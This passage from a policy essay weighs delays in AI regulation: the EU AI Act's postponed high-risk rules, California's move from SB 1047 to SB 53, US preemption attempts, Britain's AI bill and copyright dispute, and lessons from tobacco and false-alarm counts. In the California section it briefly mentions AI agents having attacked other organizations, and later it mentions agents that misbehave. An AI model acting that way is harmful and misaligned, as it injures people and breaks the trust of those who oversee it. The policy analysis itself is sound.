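|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 | Unchanged | Code of practice |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 | One standard, with the rest in development |
| High-risk AI in products, such as lifts | August 2027 | August 2028 | As for high-risk uses |

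Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from the developers of general-purpose models, examine the models, order changes and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). There are no harmonised standards for these models either, and by October the Commission had not requested any. Developers rely instead on a code of practice, which gives them less legal certainty because following it does not create a legal presumption that they comply.

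So a law can take effect without standards. This is easier for general-purpose models, because one central office supervises a small number of mostly large developers. The high-risk rules cover many small companies, and some member states had not yet set up the authorities that would enforce them. Still, the EU could have copied the timetable for general-purpose models, under which developers had duties for a year before the Commission could fine them. Starting the high-risk duties on time and postponing only the fines would have produced documents and experience during the wait. But small companies might have paid to comply twice, first by guessing what the standards would require and again when the standards appeared.

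People still have some protection during the delay, because legislators did not wait for a technical standard when the harm was obvious. Bans on practices such as social scoring have applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The law that postponed the high-risk rules also banned, from December 2026, AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

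### California's year of study

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of what people used them for. He called for rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading, and asked three experts, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, to prepare a report. They published a draft in March 2025 and the final version in June. By the five questions, this was a good delay, because named people had a defined task and finished it within nine months.

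*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* was meant to review existing knowledge, and it draws on published research, historical cases and simulations. It takes no position on any bill. One of its main conclusions is that policy should generate more evidence through disclosure, outside evaluation and reports of harmful events. A state that starts collecting incident reports a year later has a year's less data, so this conclusion is an argument against having waited.

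SB 53 followed in September 2025. The table compares its main duties with those in SB 1047.

| Duty | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan and follow it | Yes | Yes, for large developers |
| Take reasonable care to prevent disasters | Yes | No general duty |
| Hire an independent auditor | Yes | No |
| Be able to shut a model down | Yes | No |
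| Report safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

SB 53 is less demanding than SB 1047 in almost every respect, but it still applies only to models above a computing threshold, a feature Newsom had criticized in the earlier bill. The experts may have changed his mind, since they describe thresholds as "often imperfect but necessary tools". If so, their study supported the vetoed bill on the point he had objected to.

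In June 2025, before SB 53 passed, the law professor Peter Salib predicted that rejecting bills of this kind would lead to worse law or none. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (2025), he points out that the usual complaints about SB 1047 (vague terms, understaffed regulators, heavier burdens on small firms) apply to almost any law. He thinks a critic should have to say what a better text would look like and why a legislature is likely to pass it. He also argues that SB 1047 was mild because it covered only companies that spent over $100 million on training and let them choose their own safeguards. That description is slightly generous, because the bill required a shutdown capability.

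Salib's worry that California would get no law at all proved too pessimistic. Nobody knows what audits and a duty of care would have achieved, so nobody can say whether the law it did get is worse than SB 1047. Newsom's 2026 recommendations bring back independent testing and emergency shutdown, which suggests that SB 1047 had identified useful powers early. His defenders can reply that he asked for these powers only after AI agents had attacked other organizations, and that a cautious government should add powers as evidence appears.

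The delay is hardest to defend for the duties in both texts. California did not need an expert report to find out whether developers should publish their safety plans and report accidents. It could have required both from 2025 and left audits and the duty of care for later. On the evidence so far, the extra year gave California a law that its governor would sign, but the text is not clearly better.

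### Waiting for Washington

Some politicians want states to stop making AI laws until there is a national one. A 2025 proposal in Congress would have barred state AI laws for ten years. Congress removed bans of this kind from a budget bill and then from the annual defence bill, according to the newsletter article *Becoming Ungovernable*. In March 2026 the White House tried again with a four-page framework. It asked Congress to override state laws that impose undue burdens but to let states keep their powers over matters such as children's safety.

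The case for a single standard is serious. A developer sells the same model in every state, so if the states disagree, it must either follow many sets of rules or follow the strictest state's rules nationwide. Salib reports that the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein and the policy writer Dean Ball worry that one state's attitude to risk may not represent the nation's, and that state governments lack the resources to enforce such a technical law. Some supporters also see a ban as a period in which Congress could learn how people use AI before it writes permanent rules.

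The trouble is that a ban on state laws would remove one of the main ways to learn. California receives incident reports because a state law requires them. Differences between states can also show which rules work, at least for local uses such as hiring. (They are less informative about frontier models, because a developer that changes a model to satisfy California will probably sell the changed model everywhere.)

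Salib's best argument against the ban is that Congress can override state laws whenever it likes, so it can wait to see whether they conflict. When he wrote, no state had a law aimed at catastrophic AI risk. California, New York and Illinois now have such laws, and the three are similar. Salib thought this likely, arguing that states would find it easier to copy a good law than to invent their own. State laws on other AI topics vary more, and the case for a single standard is stronger there.

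The ten-year ban looks poor when judged by the five questions. It would have suspended state protections while states waited for Congress to write a safety law, and Congress had no deadline for writing one. A better version would last perhaps two years, keep reporting duties in force, and automatically return the states' powers if Congress had not passed a law by then.

In May 2026 President Trump also postponed an executive order on AI oversight, after officials had sent invitations to the signing. Engadget's *Trump postpones AI oversight executive order* reports that an early version would have compelled companies to share advanced models with the government before launch. The version due to be signed made this voluntary, with models to be shared 90 days before release. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks reportedly told Trump that even the voluntary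 version could slow development. Trump said he feared the order "could have been a blocker".

This delay does worst on the five questions. Trump said he disliked parts of the order, but he named no evidence he was waiting for and set no date for a new draft. The order would have produced evidence, because officials could have examined some models three months before their public release.

The leading AI companies accepted some oversight in a voluntary accord their heads signed with Trump, but any of them can leave it. Americans still depended mainly on the states for binding rules on catastrophic risk.

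### Britain's two kinds of waiting

In 2026 the British government chose to seek international principles before introducing an AI bill. It is therefore waiting for an agreement with other governments, and more research may do little to bring that closer. Waiting for one is a sensible reason to postpone a limit on frontier development, since most of the developers are abroad and a British limit alone would barely restrain them.

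It is a much weaker reason to postpone rules that work within one country. Britain can require companies to report incidents without other countries' consent, and the government already plans to. It could also give AISI a legal right to test models sold in Britain, to replace the current voluntary agreements.

A British dispute over copyright shows that a policy can remain unsettled after evidence has been gathered. Ministers wanted to let AI companies train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. A law passed in 2025 required them to assess the economic effects of several options, and they published the assessment in March 2026, after a consultation that drew more than 11,500 responses. Of those who used the online survey, 3 per cent supported the government's plan and 88 per cent wanted stronger copyright protection. Respondents chose to take part, so these figures do not measure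 public opinion.

The government dropped its plan, and *Becoming Ungovernable* reports that this left it without a workable position. Creative industries thought the plan took away their rights, while AI companies thought it restricted them too much. Better economic estimates could not have settled whose claim deserved priority. A dispute over how much liberty to give up for safety could end the same way.

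### Tobacco and the demand for proof

Tobacco is the best-known case of an industry using doubt to delay regulation. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) recounts how, for decades, cigarette companies paid for research that cast doubt on the harm from smoking. S. J. Green, who had led research at British American Tobacco while it was concealing evidence, later wrote that insisting on scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay", and that guilty parties tend to respond this way first.

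Innocent companies and scientists with nothing to sell also want proof before they accept a restriction, so Green's "always" goes too far. But his own company shows why it matters who has to produce the evidence. The companies that asked for more proof already held some of it and profited from every year of doubt, so they had a strong reason never to be satisfied. AI developers are in a similar position when they control the records that would show how often their agents misbehave.

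Unlike cigarette makers, several heads of AI companies warn about the dangers of their own products, which limits the comparison. Hiscott suggests the cynical explanation that the warnings make regulators rely on the companies for advice. Even if that is right, regulators need different safeguards against companies that exaggerate danger than against companies that hide it, though independent testing helps with both.

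Tobacco is also an easy case to choose in hindsight because the warnings turned out to be right, so a fair record has to include cases where the warnings were wrong.

### Counting false alarms

The European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013) includes a review of 88 cases that people had described as false alarms. The reviewers judged that only four were false alarms. Supporters of early action often cite this as evidence that governments rarely overreact.

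The review's count of four proven false alarms in 88 cases doesn't show what share of all warnings prove false, because the cases were ones that somebody had complained about, not a random sample. The count also leaves out chemicals that scientists still disagree about, although regulating them may have been a mistake. It excludes expensive rules that remove a small but real danger too, and many critics of regulation have exactly those rules in mind. The review does show that people often call a warning false without good grounds.

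Any count of this kind has a deeper problem. Suppose scientists issue 100 correct warnings and 100 wrong ones, and governments act on half of each.

| | Government acts | Government does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Warning is right | 50 cases: no disaster | 50 cases: disaster |
| Warning is wrong | 50 cases: no disaster, but lost benefits | 50 cases: no disaster |

Suppose governments ignored 50 warnings that proved right and made rules in response to 100 others, after which no disaster followed. A historian who starts from famous disasters will find only the 50 ignored warnings, and may conclude that governments should always listen. Among the other 100, successes and false alarms look much alike, and to tell them apart the historian has to know what would have happened without the rule. The benefits lost to a mistaken rule are just as hard to see, because a product that was never made leaves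 no customers to interview.

The air bag rule and the Montreal Protocol are easier to judge than most cases because outsiders could measure the results in road deaths and atmospheric ozone. AI has no comparable measure yet. Nobody can say how many job applicants will be treated unfairly, or how many useful products will reach the market, because Europe postponed its high-risk rules.

Case histories are better evidence about how delays work in practice. One can usually find out whether someone promised a result, who controlled the evidence and whether it came on time. In the AI cases, the Californian experts and the British copyright officials were assigned specific reports and delivered them. The European standards bodies also had a specific task, but they needed agreement among many countries and industries and have repeatedly been late. The American delays did not require anyone to deliver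 a specific product. These cases are few, recent and prominent, so they give at best a rough idea of what to expect from the next delay.

Earlier delays suggest how to write a postponement. The EU could have given the standards bodies a final deadline, kept in force a basic duty to document high-risk systems, and required the Commission to issue its own technical specifications if the bodies missed the deadline. Companies would have had a fixed date to plan for, and the rules would have started with usable instructions even if the standards bodies had not yet agreed.
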